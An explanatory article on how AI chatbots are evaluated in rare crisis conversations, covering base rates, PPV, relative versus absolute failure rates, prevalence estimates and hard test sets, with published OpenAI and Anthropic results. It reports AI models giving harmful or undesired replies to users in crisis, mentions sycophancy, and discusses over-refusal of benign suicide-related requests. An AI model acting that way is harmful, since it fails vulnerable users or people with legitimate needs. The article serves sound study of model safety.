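# Evaluating AI models on rare, high-stakes conversations

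## Crisis conversations and the rates used to judge a model

A crisis conversation is one in which a chatbot user shows signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis, mania or a comparable emergency. These are a tiny share of chatbot conversations, but a bad reply can matter a great deal. Companies that build the models have begun to publish figures on how well their models respond. Some of these figures come from test conversations and others from production traffic, the real conversations that users have with a released model.

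In October 2025, OpenAI published one of the best-known of these figures. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reported that an update to ChatGPT's default model had made replies that fall short of the company's desired behavior 65% to 80% less common across several areas of mental health. This large improvement may well be real, but we can't tell from the percentage alone how many people the update helped or how many still receive a bad reply. To work that out, we would need to know what OpenAI counted as falling short, how common such replies were before the update, how reliably the company could find them, and whether it was counting replies, conversations or people. We would also need some reason to think that a reply that falls short does harm.

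### Replying, detecting and predicting

Discussions of how an AI system "handles suicide risk" often conflate three tasks: replying well to a person in crisis, detecting that a person is in crisis, and predicting who will later attempt or die by suicide. A system can be good at one and poor at the others, so an error rate measured on one task should not be used to judge another.

To measure how well a model replies, evaluators count failures, which are replies that a grader (a person or another model) judges to fall short of a stated standard. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate simulated conversations on five aspects, including whether the chatbot guides the user to human care and whether it converses supportively. The clinicians rated each aspect "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" or "high potential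 for harm". A chatbot gets the middle grade if it overwhelms the user with a long list of resources, and the worst if it gives no crisis resources when the user needs them. Counting the middle grade as a failure could change the failure rate considerably.

OpenAI's own publications give two different standards for what are evidently the same scores. In the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical supplement to the announcement, a model grader checks only that a reply contains nothing the company's policy disallows. On a test about delusions, psychosis and mania, the August version of the model passed 27% of the time and the October version 93%. The announcement describes the scores as the share of replies "compliant with our desired behaviors". A reply can fall short of what is desired without containing anything forbidden, so it is hard to know how bad the August model's failures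 were. Under either description, the scores measure only the model's replies, because a grader who reads only the transcript cannot know what the user did next.

In detection, the true case is instead a person or a message in crisis. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a small classifier alongside the model that writes the replies. It scans conversations on Claude.ai and, when it finds signs of suicidal thinking, brings up a banner pointing to helplines. Anthropic also wants it to flag fiction centered on suicide. *MindGuard* (2026), which presents detectors for mental health chatbots, puts a message in the self-harm category only if it indicates imminent risk. It counts depression without suicidal thoughts as safe, along with figures of speech such as "drowning in work". Flagging a novelist who is drafting a suicide scene would be correct for Anthropic's detector and presumably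 a false alarm for MindGuard's, so comparing the two detectors' error rates would mean little.

Detecting a crisis and replying to it are close enough that some researchers score them together. The rubric that Bentley and colleagues used gives the worst grade for missing a sign of risk and the middle grade for seeing risk where there is none. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) scored the two tasks separately. They tested three models on sorting users' messages into six kinds of crisis or none, and five models on replying, with each reply scored from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Separate scores are useful because a model can recognize a crisis but answer with a stock paragraph, or answer kindly but miss what the user was hinting at.

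Prediction differs from both because the outcomes it is checked against have not happened yet. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed studies that tried to forecast either death by suicide or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment. They excluded studies whose only outcome was suicidal thoughts. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues say they "do not claim predictive validity" for their crisis categories.

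Predicting suicide is harder than detecting suicidal thoughts mostly because suicide has a much lower base rate, the share of a group in which something is present. SAMHSA (2026), the US federal agency for mental health and substance use, estimated from the 2025 national survey that 5.3% of adults had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year and 0.9% attempted it. For 2024, CDC's *About Suicide Prevention* page reports 14.3 million adults with serious thoughts of suicide and 48,824 deaths among people of all ages. A detector that flagged all 14.3 million of those adults and nobody else would detect suicidal thoughts perfectly. But even if everyone who died was among them, its flag would correctly predict death within the year for only about 1 person in 290.

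### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Graders, detectors and predictors can all make the same two errors, missing a true case or flagging a non-case. A table comparing the verdicts with the truth is the usual way to track these errors. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In an example based on that comparison, a million people take a test that gives the right answer for 99% of those who have the disease and 99% of those who don't.

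| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 99 (true positives) | 9,999 (false positives) | 10,098 |
| Test negative | 1 (false negative) | 989,901 (true negatives) | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test detects, here 99 of 100, or 99%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly identifies as negative, here 989,901 of 999,900, also 99%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a positive result who have the condition, here 99 of 10,098, or about 1%. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns of the table, and PPV along the top row. Machine learning researchers call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision", and OpenAI uses those terms.

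Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above, this is (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999), or about 0.0098. The first term in the denominator is the share of people who are true positives, and the second is the share who are false positives. When a condition is rare, the second term is much larger than the first, because even a small error rate applies to nearly everyone.

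The formula also shows that improving the PPV depends mostly on raising specificity. Raising sensitivity from 99% to 100% catches one more person and leaves the PPV at about 1%. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.99% cuts the false positives from 9,999 to about 100 and raises the PPV to roughly 50%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a test that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.99% of these people, a higher rate than the test in the table, but would find none of the sick.

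A developer usually has to trade one kind of error for the other when setting the threshold at which the system raises a flag. Monaghan and colleagues give the example of a blood measure for prostate cancer, where a higher cutoff raised specificity from 16% to 57% but lowered sensitivity from 98% to 72%. OpenAI similarly says in its footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

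Sensitivity and specificity are roughly stable properties of a test, according to Monaghan and colleagues, although the choice of population can shift them. PPV varies with how common the condition is. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) cite an example from Germany's public health institute of a rapid coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. When 5 people in 10,000 have the infection, the PPV is 2%. When 1 in 10 has it, the PPV is 82%. Researchers often use samples in which half the examples are true cases, and a PPV measured on such a sample can be very high but mean very little in the field. The test in the table above would have a PPV of 99% on such a sample.

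People find this hard, even when their job involves it. Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems of this kind to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of them got the PPV wrong. Earlier research suggests that people make such mistakes because they ignore the base rate or confuse the chance that a sick person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is sick.

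### Relative reductions and absolute rates

OpenAI's 65% to 80% is a relative reduction, which is the fall in a failure rate as a share of the old rate. An absolute rate is the number of failures per stated number of turns, conversations or users. In Anthropic's published results for longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of scenarios and the later Claude Opus 4.5 in 86%. Failures fell from 44 to 14 per 100 scenarios, a relative reduction of 30/44, or 68%. If they had fallen from 44 to 14 per 100,000, the relative reduction would still be 68%, but the improvement would prevent 30 failures per 100,000 scenarios instead of 30,000.

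Medicine has long dealt with the difference between relative and absolute risk. In 1995 British regulators warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of thrombosis, and many women stopped taking it. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* cites earlier research in which both laypeople and health professionals found a treatment more convincing when they saw its relative effect. Under the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the standard guideline for reporting randomized trials, researchers should give both the absolute and the relative effect for yes-or-no outcomes. But reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8% to 20% of trials reported both.

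Relative figures are still useful. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* explains that they tend to vary less than absolute figures across groups with different starting risks, which makes them easier to apply in other settings, but warns that on their own they invite overstatement when the outcome is rare. If relative figures were similarly stable for chatbots, the relative reduction on a difficult test might be a fair guide to the relative reduction in ordinary use. Whether they are has to be tested, and a developer who reports only the relative figure makes that harder.

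A percentage improvement can be ambiguous without a starting rate. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported that "safe-response performance improved by 50%" in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gave no starting rate. A rise in safe replies from 60% to 90% would be a 50% improvement and would reduce failures by three quarters. A rise from 40% to 60% would also be a 50% improvement, but would reduce failures by only a third. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the rate might have gone from 40% to 90%.

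### Turns, conversations and users

A failure rate also needs a unit. The smallest in common use is the turn, which is one user message and the model's reply to it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use this unit in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their graders label only the final reply in each conversation, and the paper reports some of the resulting rates per 100,000. Bentley and colleagues instead rate whole conversations of up to 20 turns and grade each aspect by the worst thing the chatbot does.

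We can't convert a per-reply failure rate into a per-conversation rate without knowing how failures are spread across conversations. Suppose 1% of replies are failures and every conversation runs for 20 turns. If each reply fails independently, the share of conversations with at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If failures cluster completely, so that a conversation with one failure fails at every turn, the share is 1%. Some clustering seems likely. Anthropic observes that a model treats the earlier dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent with it, which makes a conversation harder to correct once it has drifted in a bad direction.

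The rate also depends on whether it counts users or messages. A single message is enough to count a user, but that user's other messages lower the share of messages. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of users active in a given week but 0.01% of messages. Researchers who build detectors also choose between classifying users and classifying posts. Of 26 studies covered in *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection*, 18 classified users and 8 classified individual posts.

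Finally, a model's failure rate depends on which turns are counted in the denominator. If one message in 10,000 comes from a person in crisis, and the model fails on a tenth of those, its failure rate is 10% of crisis turns and 1 per 100,000 of all turns. Both rates are correct, but they give very different impressions. OpenAI's 65% to 80% figure refers to replies in sensitive conversations, so its unit is the turn and its denominator includes only the turns in those conversations. The company did not publish the failure rate in production traffic for either the period before the update or the period after it.

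## How rare crisis conversations are

Most discussion of how often people in crisis talk to chatbots relies on one set of estimates, which OpenAI published in October 2025 alongside its 65% to 80% figure. The company estimated what share of weekly users and what share of all messages showed signs of each of three things: suicidal planning, psychosis or mania, and emotional reliance. Emotional reliance means an unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT, such as one that displaces relationships or obligations. It isn't an emergency in itself, but OpenAI tracks it the same way.

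| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, 800 million users | People per week, 1.2 billion users (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal ideation or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

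### From shares to people

The numbers of people are calculated as percentages of ChatGPT's weekly users, which OpenAI's chief executive had recently put at 800 million, according to Raicu in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. For example, 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. The rows can't be added together because some users show more than one kind of sign.

The last column is much less reliable. In September 2026 OpenAI reported, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, a total that may include products other than ChatGPT. Multiplying that total by the 2025 rates is accurate only if the rates stayed the same while the number of users grew by half, and they may not have. Raicu points to an earlier OpenAI statement that, by May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Newer users may therefore differ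 from the 2025 users in age, language and how readily they confide in a chatbot.

Press accounts have repeated OpenAI's 2025 estimate but changed what it measures. In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* used the 2025 data to report that more than a million users a week "discuss suicide and self-harm". But OpenAI had counted only users whose conversations contained explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, and the number who discuss suicide in any way is presumably much larger. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that 0.15% of users "express suicidal intent", a stronger claim than OpenAI's, which included "potential" intent.

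### Why the user and message shares differ

Because people in crisis also write about other things, the share of users is higher than the share of messages in every row. If both shares use the same definition, they are related as follows:

message share / user share = (share of these users' messages that show the sign) × (messages they send, relative to the average user)

For psychosis and mania, the left side is 0.01/0.07, or about one seventh. If users who show these signs send as many messages as anyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows a sign. If they send twice as many, it is one in fourteen. OpenAI hasn't published how many messages these users send, so we can't separate the two explanations. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, since a published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, which by itself moves the ratio between about 1 in 14 and 1 in 5.

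The same division for suicide gives one third, but that number means little because the two shares use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit indicators of planning or intent. The share of messages is much broader, covering explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses test messages at three levels adapted from a standard clinical scale: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, and thoughts with some intent to act. A user who expressed only the passive wish would probably add to OpenAI's message share but not to its user share. The share of weekly users who show any sign of suicidal thinking must therefore be at least 0.15%, and could be several times that.

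A longer window would also raise the share of users with at least one such conversation, while the share of messages would stay roughly the same. Over a year, the share of users would be close to 0.15% if the same people had these conversations every week, but it could approach 8% if they were different people every week and the user base were otherwise fixed. The weekly 0.15% therefore isn't comparable to SAMHSA's estimate that 5.3% of US adults had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, and the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are unusually safe. SAMHSA also asked people about their thoughts, whereas OpenAI could count only those who typed them.

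### Counts from public conversations and a mental health app

Researchers outside the companies can count conversations that users have made public. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, analyzed 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. A language model scored each one from 0 to 2 on how central mental health was, how far the user was seeking help, how much clinical language appeared, and how severe the distress was. The researchers counted 1,317 mental health conversations (0.21%) under a conservative definition, which required an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem. They counted 30,394 (4.90%) under an expansive definition, which required only that mental health come up at least peripherally.

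The two estimates differ by a factor of 23, although they come from the same conversations and the same classifier. Sampling error explains almost none of the gap, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.20% to 0.22% and from 4.84% to 4.95%. Neither estimate measures how often crisis conversations occur. The conservative definition would include someone asking for help with exam anxiety and leave out a suicidal user who never asked for help. McBain and colleagues recommend that future reports separate crisis conversations, clinically framed ones and broadly emotional ones, which would at least show which kind a given percentage describes.

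Those narrow intervals also make the estimates look more certain than they are. Two human reviewers labeled 370 randomly selected conversations as related to mental health or not, and they disagreed on 22 of them (6%), a larger share than the 4.90% of the collection that met the expansive definition. Against the final human labels, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a PPV of 67%. Together, these figures imply that about a tenth of the 370 conversations concerned mental health, roughly twice the expansive estimate for the whole collection. The reviewers may have applied a looser standard, or the 370 may have been unlike the rest, but either way the 4.90% is uncertain by far more than 0.05 percentage points.

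Crisis conversations should be more common in a product that people use to talk about their mental health, such as Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without seeing any automated verdicts. The clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content in 6 of them, or 1.0% (95% confidence interval about 0.4% to 2.2%). This count includes self-injury without suicidal intent, which OpenAI's definitions for its suicide figures do not mention. A conversation also offers more chances than a single message for a sign of crisis to appear, so the gap between 1.0% of Ash conversations and 0.05% of ChatGPT messages exaggerates the difference between the two groups of users.

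Anthropic has published less about how common crisis conversations are. Its post on user well-being gives test scores but not the share of conversations that involve a crisis. Counting how often its helpline banner appears wouldn't give that share, because the banner is also meant to appear for fiction about suicide. In a separate study of emotional conversations, Anthropic found that Claude resisted the user's request in fewer than 10% of coaching or counseling chats, typically for safety reasons. That figure isn't a crisis rate either, because it includes refusals to give dangerous weight-loss advice as well as refusals related to self-harm, and most people in crisis don't ask for anything Claude would refuse.

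### What surveys count

Surveys produce far higher percentages. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, which RAND ran in November 2025. According to the full paper, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% had ever used a chatbot for mental health advice, or about 8.2 million young people. Of these users, 42.8% did so at least monthly and 16.6% at least weekly, which is about 8% and 3% of everyone in the age group.

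The share of adults who have used language models for mental health purposes varies widely with the group surveyed. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists two US samples of about 1,800 people each, in which the shares were 24% and 35%. The share was 49% among 499 US adults with a past or present mental health condition, 40% in the paper's own sample of first-year psychology students, and 5% among 428 US students in early 2024. One review that the paper cites found estimates from 3% to 70%.

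These results are compatible with McBain and colleagues' 0.21%. A survey counts anyone who has ever asked a chatbot about anxiety, even if they did so in only one of a thousand conversations, while a count of transcripts includes the other 999 as well. "Mental health advice" also includes much that is not a crisis, so the 19.2% figure indicates how many young people might turn to a chatbot if they were in danger, but is very weak evidence of how many have. Surveys can also measure what transcripts can't, such as whether users told anyone. In the RAND survey, 63.3% of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one, so parents and doctors would be poor sources for a count.

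### What moves the estimates

McBain and colleagues show how much depends on the definition, and the population matters nearly as much. Their collection contains only conversations that users chose to make public, according to the summary in epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026). People in crisis are probably less willing to share their conversations, so the collection probably understates how common such conversations are. The Ash users had all agreed to let researchers use their data. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that these users may differ from others in distress, trust or engagement, but there is no obvious way to tell whether this makes the 1.0% too high or too low.

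People also don't always express themselves in words that a classifier recognizes. One Ash user invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colors stood for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the app's safety classifier did not trigger, although the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. A count based on the classifier would have missed those messages. Other warning signs emerge only over the course of a conversation, and OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognize these. An estimate based on single messages would tend to miss them, and OpenAI's 0.15% figure excludes implicit signs by definition.

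A developer's choice of threshold can matter as much as any of this. An AI judge made four passes over 10,000 Ash conversations from September 2025. It flagged 576 as possibly involving suicide or self-harm if one pass was enough, but 258 if three had to agree. OpenAI warns that, because such conversations are so uncommon, small differences in measurement "can have a significant impact on the numbers we report". A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce two thirds of OpenAI's 0.15%. The company adds that its estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behavior change, and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. If it announced next year that the 0.15% had fallen to 0.10%, outsiders could not tell whether fewer users were suicidal or the detector had become stricter.

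### What no one outside the companies can check

In its announcement, OpenAI gave no sample size or margin of error for its prevalence estimates, and no sensitivity or specificity for the system that detected the conversations. It also didn't say whether it corrected the estimates for false positives, or which languages, age groups or kinds of account it included. Outsiders can check the multiplication in the table above, but not the percentages.

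In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo of the usage reports that AI companies publish, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that gathers and analyzes real conversations. Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, has argued that companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. That may explain why the prevalence estimates were published beside a large improvement and without the failure rates. It doesn't explain as well why they were published at all, since they suggest that a million users a week may be planning suicide. Researchers cite the estimates because they have little else. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of how people with suicidal thoughts and other serious mental health problems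 use AI for support, relies on OpenAI's 0.15% for the scale of the problem.

There are good reasons not to share the transcripts, which contain some of the most private things people write. As a compromise, in 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR study its usage data. Claude read about 250,000 conversations for each group and answered the group's own questions about them. The researchers received only tallies and short descriptions of clusters of similar conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes this as probably the first time outsiders have run public, independent studies of an AI company's own data.

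This method can undercount or overcount rare events. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. If one conversation in 10,000 showed signs of psychosis, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 of them, and if the tool spread those over several clusters, it might drop some or all of those clusters. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) also warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, and the results will overstate how often things go wrong. A well-designed yes-or-no question about crisis would avoid much of this overcounting. But the researchers never saw a raw conversation, so they could not read a random sample and decide for themselves who was in crisis, as the clinicians did with Ash.

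## How hard test sets are built and what their scores mean

If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about one such message, and a developer can learn very little from one good reply. Developers therefore rely heavily on hard sets, which are test conversations chosen because models are likely to fail on them. OpenAI says it uses hard sets because these conversations are too rare for it to rely on real traffic alone, and because hard cases let it measure progress more precisely.

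Models fail more often on a hard test set, so it takes fewer prompts to detect a difference between them. Suppose a new model fails half as often as the old one. If the failure rates are 28% and 14%, about 130 prompts per model give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the rates are 1.4% and 0.7%, the same chance requires about 3,300 prompts per model. However, the failure rate on a hard set depends on how the developer chose the set as well as on the model.

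### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's October 2025 addendum uses hard test sets called Production Benchmarks. OpenAI built them around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". The sets cover 13 categories of disallowed content, from harassment to self-harm. Two categories were new that month, emotional reliance and "mental health", the latter covering isolated delusions, psychosis and mania. Each score is the share of replies that pass an automated grader's check for disallowed content.

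The name suggests that the cases come from production traffic, but OpenAI's addendum and announcement don't specify whether they are real, edited or invented conversations, or whether ChatGPT's other safeguards were active. One of those safeguards reroutes sensitive conversations to safer models. If it was inactive during the tests, ChatGPT as a whole may have failed less often than the scores imply.

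| Test set | August 2025 model | October 2025 model | Relative reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new set) | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance (new set) | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |
| Suicide and self-harm (announcement only) | 77% | 91% | 61% |

OpenAI's announcement gives nearly the same scores for the two new sets. Each score comes from more than 1,000 conversations, so sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way. The announcement gives the August model a suicide score of 77%, while the addendum gives it self-harm scores of 87% and 81%. No weighted average of 87% and 81% gives 77%, so the suicide score comes from a different set or standard.

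In the addendum, OpenAI marks the August model's scores on the two new sets with asterisks because the sets didn't exist when that model launched, and OpenAI tested it on them later. The new sets show by far the largest gains, 65 and 47 percentage points. In the 11 older categories, the changes range from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of 12.5. The October update targeted mental health and emotional reliance, so a successful update should produce larger gains there. But a set built around the failures of existing models can also make the next model look better than it is.

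### The selection effect

Chatbots' replies are partly random, so a model can fail a prompt once and pass it the next time. Suppose a model fails prompt *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. A developer runs a large pool of prompts once each and keeps the ones that fail. The share of the pool that fails once is E[p], the average of *p* over all prompts, and the share that would fail twice in a row is E[p²]. If the same model runs the selected prompts again, its expected failure rate is therefore

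E[p²] / E[p]

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that *p* follows a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, in which most prompts almost never fail and a few fail fairly often. The average failure rate, E[p], is 1%, and E[p²] is 0.1%, so the selected prompts fail E[p²]/E[p] = 10% of the time on a second run. Because the developer chose only prompts that failed on the first run, the measured failure rate drops from 100% to 10% even though the model hasn't changed.

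Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Its size depends on how repeatable the failures are. If each prompt either always fails or never fails, the selected prompts all fail again and the model shows no apparent improvement. With the Beta distribution above, stricter selection reduces the effect only slowly. Prompts that failed twice in two tries would fail the next try 17.5% of the time, and prompts that failed ten times in ten would fail it about half the time.

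This bias arises when a developer takes the old model's score from the run that selected the prompts. Running the old model again on the finished set removes the bias, because an unchanged model would then fail 10% of the time in both columns of the results table.

Selecting prompts using only the old model creates a related bias that a rerun doesn't remove. Suppose a new model also fails 1% of the whole pool, with the same spread of failure probabilities, but tends to fail on different prompts. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' failure probabilities, the new model's expected failure rate on the selected set is 1% + 9% × *r*, compared with 10% for the old model.

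| Correlation between the models' failures | Old model, rerun | New model | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | none |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 90% |

The two models are equally good on the whole pool in every row. The set contains the old model's particular weaknesses and leaves out most of the new model's. A developer could correct for this by adding an equal number of prompts that the new model failed and running both models again, but this is awkward because the new model usually doesn't exist when the developer builds the set. Using several unrelated models to select prompts would also reduce the bias.

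In OpenAI's results, regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the August model's low scores, because the asterisks indicate that OpenAI ran it on the finished sets. It failed 73% of the mental health set on that run, so it was bad at these cases and not just unlucky once. Bias from selecting with old models is harder to rule out, because OpenAI refers to "existing models" without naming them. If the August model was one of them, the October model had an advantage.

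That advantage probably doesn't account for most of the improvement on cases of this kind. If the October model were as weak overall as its predecessor, it would fail only 7% of these cases if its weaknesses were almost entirely different, which would be strange for an update to the same model. The 90% reduction may still be larger than the improvement on ordinary crisis conversations. OpenAI estimates a 65% reduction in production traffic.

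### The clinicians' comparison

OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review replies to challenging conversations. They found that the October version of GPT-5 gave fewer undesired replies than the older GPT-4o, with reductions of 39% for mental health (n = 677), 52% for suicide and self-harm (n = 630) and 42% for emotional reliance (n = 507). The sample sizes add up to 1,814, and OpenAI says the clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies, so *n* apparently counts both models' replies together.

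These reductions are smaller than the automated ones, but the two sets of results can't be compared directly. The automated tests compare the October model with the August version of GPT-5. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August model did, the October model would show a smaller improvement over GPT-4o. The standards probably differ too, because clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable, not just whether it contained disallowed content.

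The clinicians' figures are also much less precise. If the clinicians saw about 338 mental health replies from each model and objected to 30% of GPT-4o's and 18% of GPT-5's, the reduction would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 21% to 55%. The differences between 39%, 42% and 52% may therefore be noise.

Clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies. Whether that is good depends on how many replies they marked as undesirable, which OpenAI didn't publish. Two raters marking replies at random would agree 68% of the time if each marked 20% as undesirable, but only 50% of the time if each marked half, which would make 71% to 77% more impressive. Still, the clinicians found an improvement in all three areas using a different comparison model and no automated grader, which makes it harder to dismiss the automated results as an artifact.

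### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic tests single messages about suicide and self-harm with synthetic requests in three groups. Some involve clear risk, such as a user in crisis asking for dangerous information. Others are benign, such as questions about suicide prevention research. The third group is ambiguous and includes fiction and indirect expressions of distress. Anthropic doesn't describe choosing any of them because a model had failed on them. It also runs longer test conversations, and a "stress test" in which a model has to continue a real conversation that an older Claude model may have handled badly. It published these results in December 2025:

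| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-risk messages, appropriate replies | 97.2% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Benign messages, refusals | 0% | 0.075% | 0% | 0.075% |
| Longer conversations, appropriate | 56% | 78% | not given | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation, appropriate | 36% | 73% | not given | 91% |

Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97% of clear-risk messages but to only 36% of the real conversations it had to continue. Both tests covered the same subject, so nearly all of the difference comes from how they were built. A journalist could have cited Anthropic's results for this model to report that Claude "responds appropriately 97% of the time" or that it "fails in most conversations about suicide".

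The refusal rates matter because a model could pass every clear-risk test by refusing to discuss suicide at all. Such a model would fail students, novelists and bereaved relatives, as well as people in distress who want to talk. A rate of 0.075% is 3 refusals per 4,000 benign requests, so the Claude models didn't get their high scores by refusing the whole topic. Anthropic gives no separate score for the ambiguous requests, where a model is presumably most likely to be too cautious or too permissive.

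The stress test also uses selected conversations, which users shared through Claude's feedback button. Anthropic says that for a similar test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it "did not specifically filter for inappropriate responses", which implies that it did filter the conversations about suicide and self-harm for such responses. If Opus 4.1 or a closely related model wrote the bad replies, Opus 4.1 would be at the same kind of disadvantage as the old model in the calculation above. Anthropic says the test measures whether a newer model can recover from an older one's mistakes, not how well a model would respond from the start.

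Anthropic ran all of these tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before every conversation on Claude.ai. Its later publications suggest that leaving out the prompt affects the results. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had regressed somewhat in discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt had largely dealt with the problem. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the model rarely refused benign requests but, across all the harmful topics tested, gave undesirable replies to single messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The system prompt again helped. Later that month, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

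Newer models don't always do better on these tests, and a fix made in the system prompt protects only the people whose conversations include that prompt. A company that builds its own app on the same model writes its own system prompt, so the model may behave more like it did when tested without the original one.

### Tests with simulated users

Both companies wrote their own tests and graded their own models. Researchers elsewhere have built test sets that anyone can run on models from several developers. Usually, one language model plays the user and another judges the conversation.

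VERA-MH comes from Spring Health, a mental health company. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which the simulated users are based on 100 personas. Clinicians set the mix at 30% high risk of suicide, 30% medium risk, 30% low risk and 10% no risk, as a control group. Other traits, such as age, social isolation and willingness to disclose, vary at random. The recommended test runs two conversations per persona, each up to 30 turns long. The judge then answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, starting with those about the most serious possible harms. The first serious fault it finds in any of the five areas determines that area's rating and shows the developer what went wrong.

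This design avoids the selection effect because nobody chose the personas on the grounds that a particular model had failed on them. The mix of personas is still artificial. Nine in ten are at some risk of suicide, so a failure rate on VERA-MH mostly reflects conversations with people at risk, weighted by how the clinicians divided the personas.

Bentley and colleagues checked an earlier version, with 10 personas, against human judgment. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, and the main automated judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. These are good results for such a difficult judgment, although the clinicians worked for the company that designed the test. When clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high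 potential for harm", the two ends of the rating scale. The four models tried as judges identified 77% to 85% of the ratings that the consensus put in the most harmful category.

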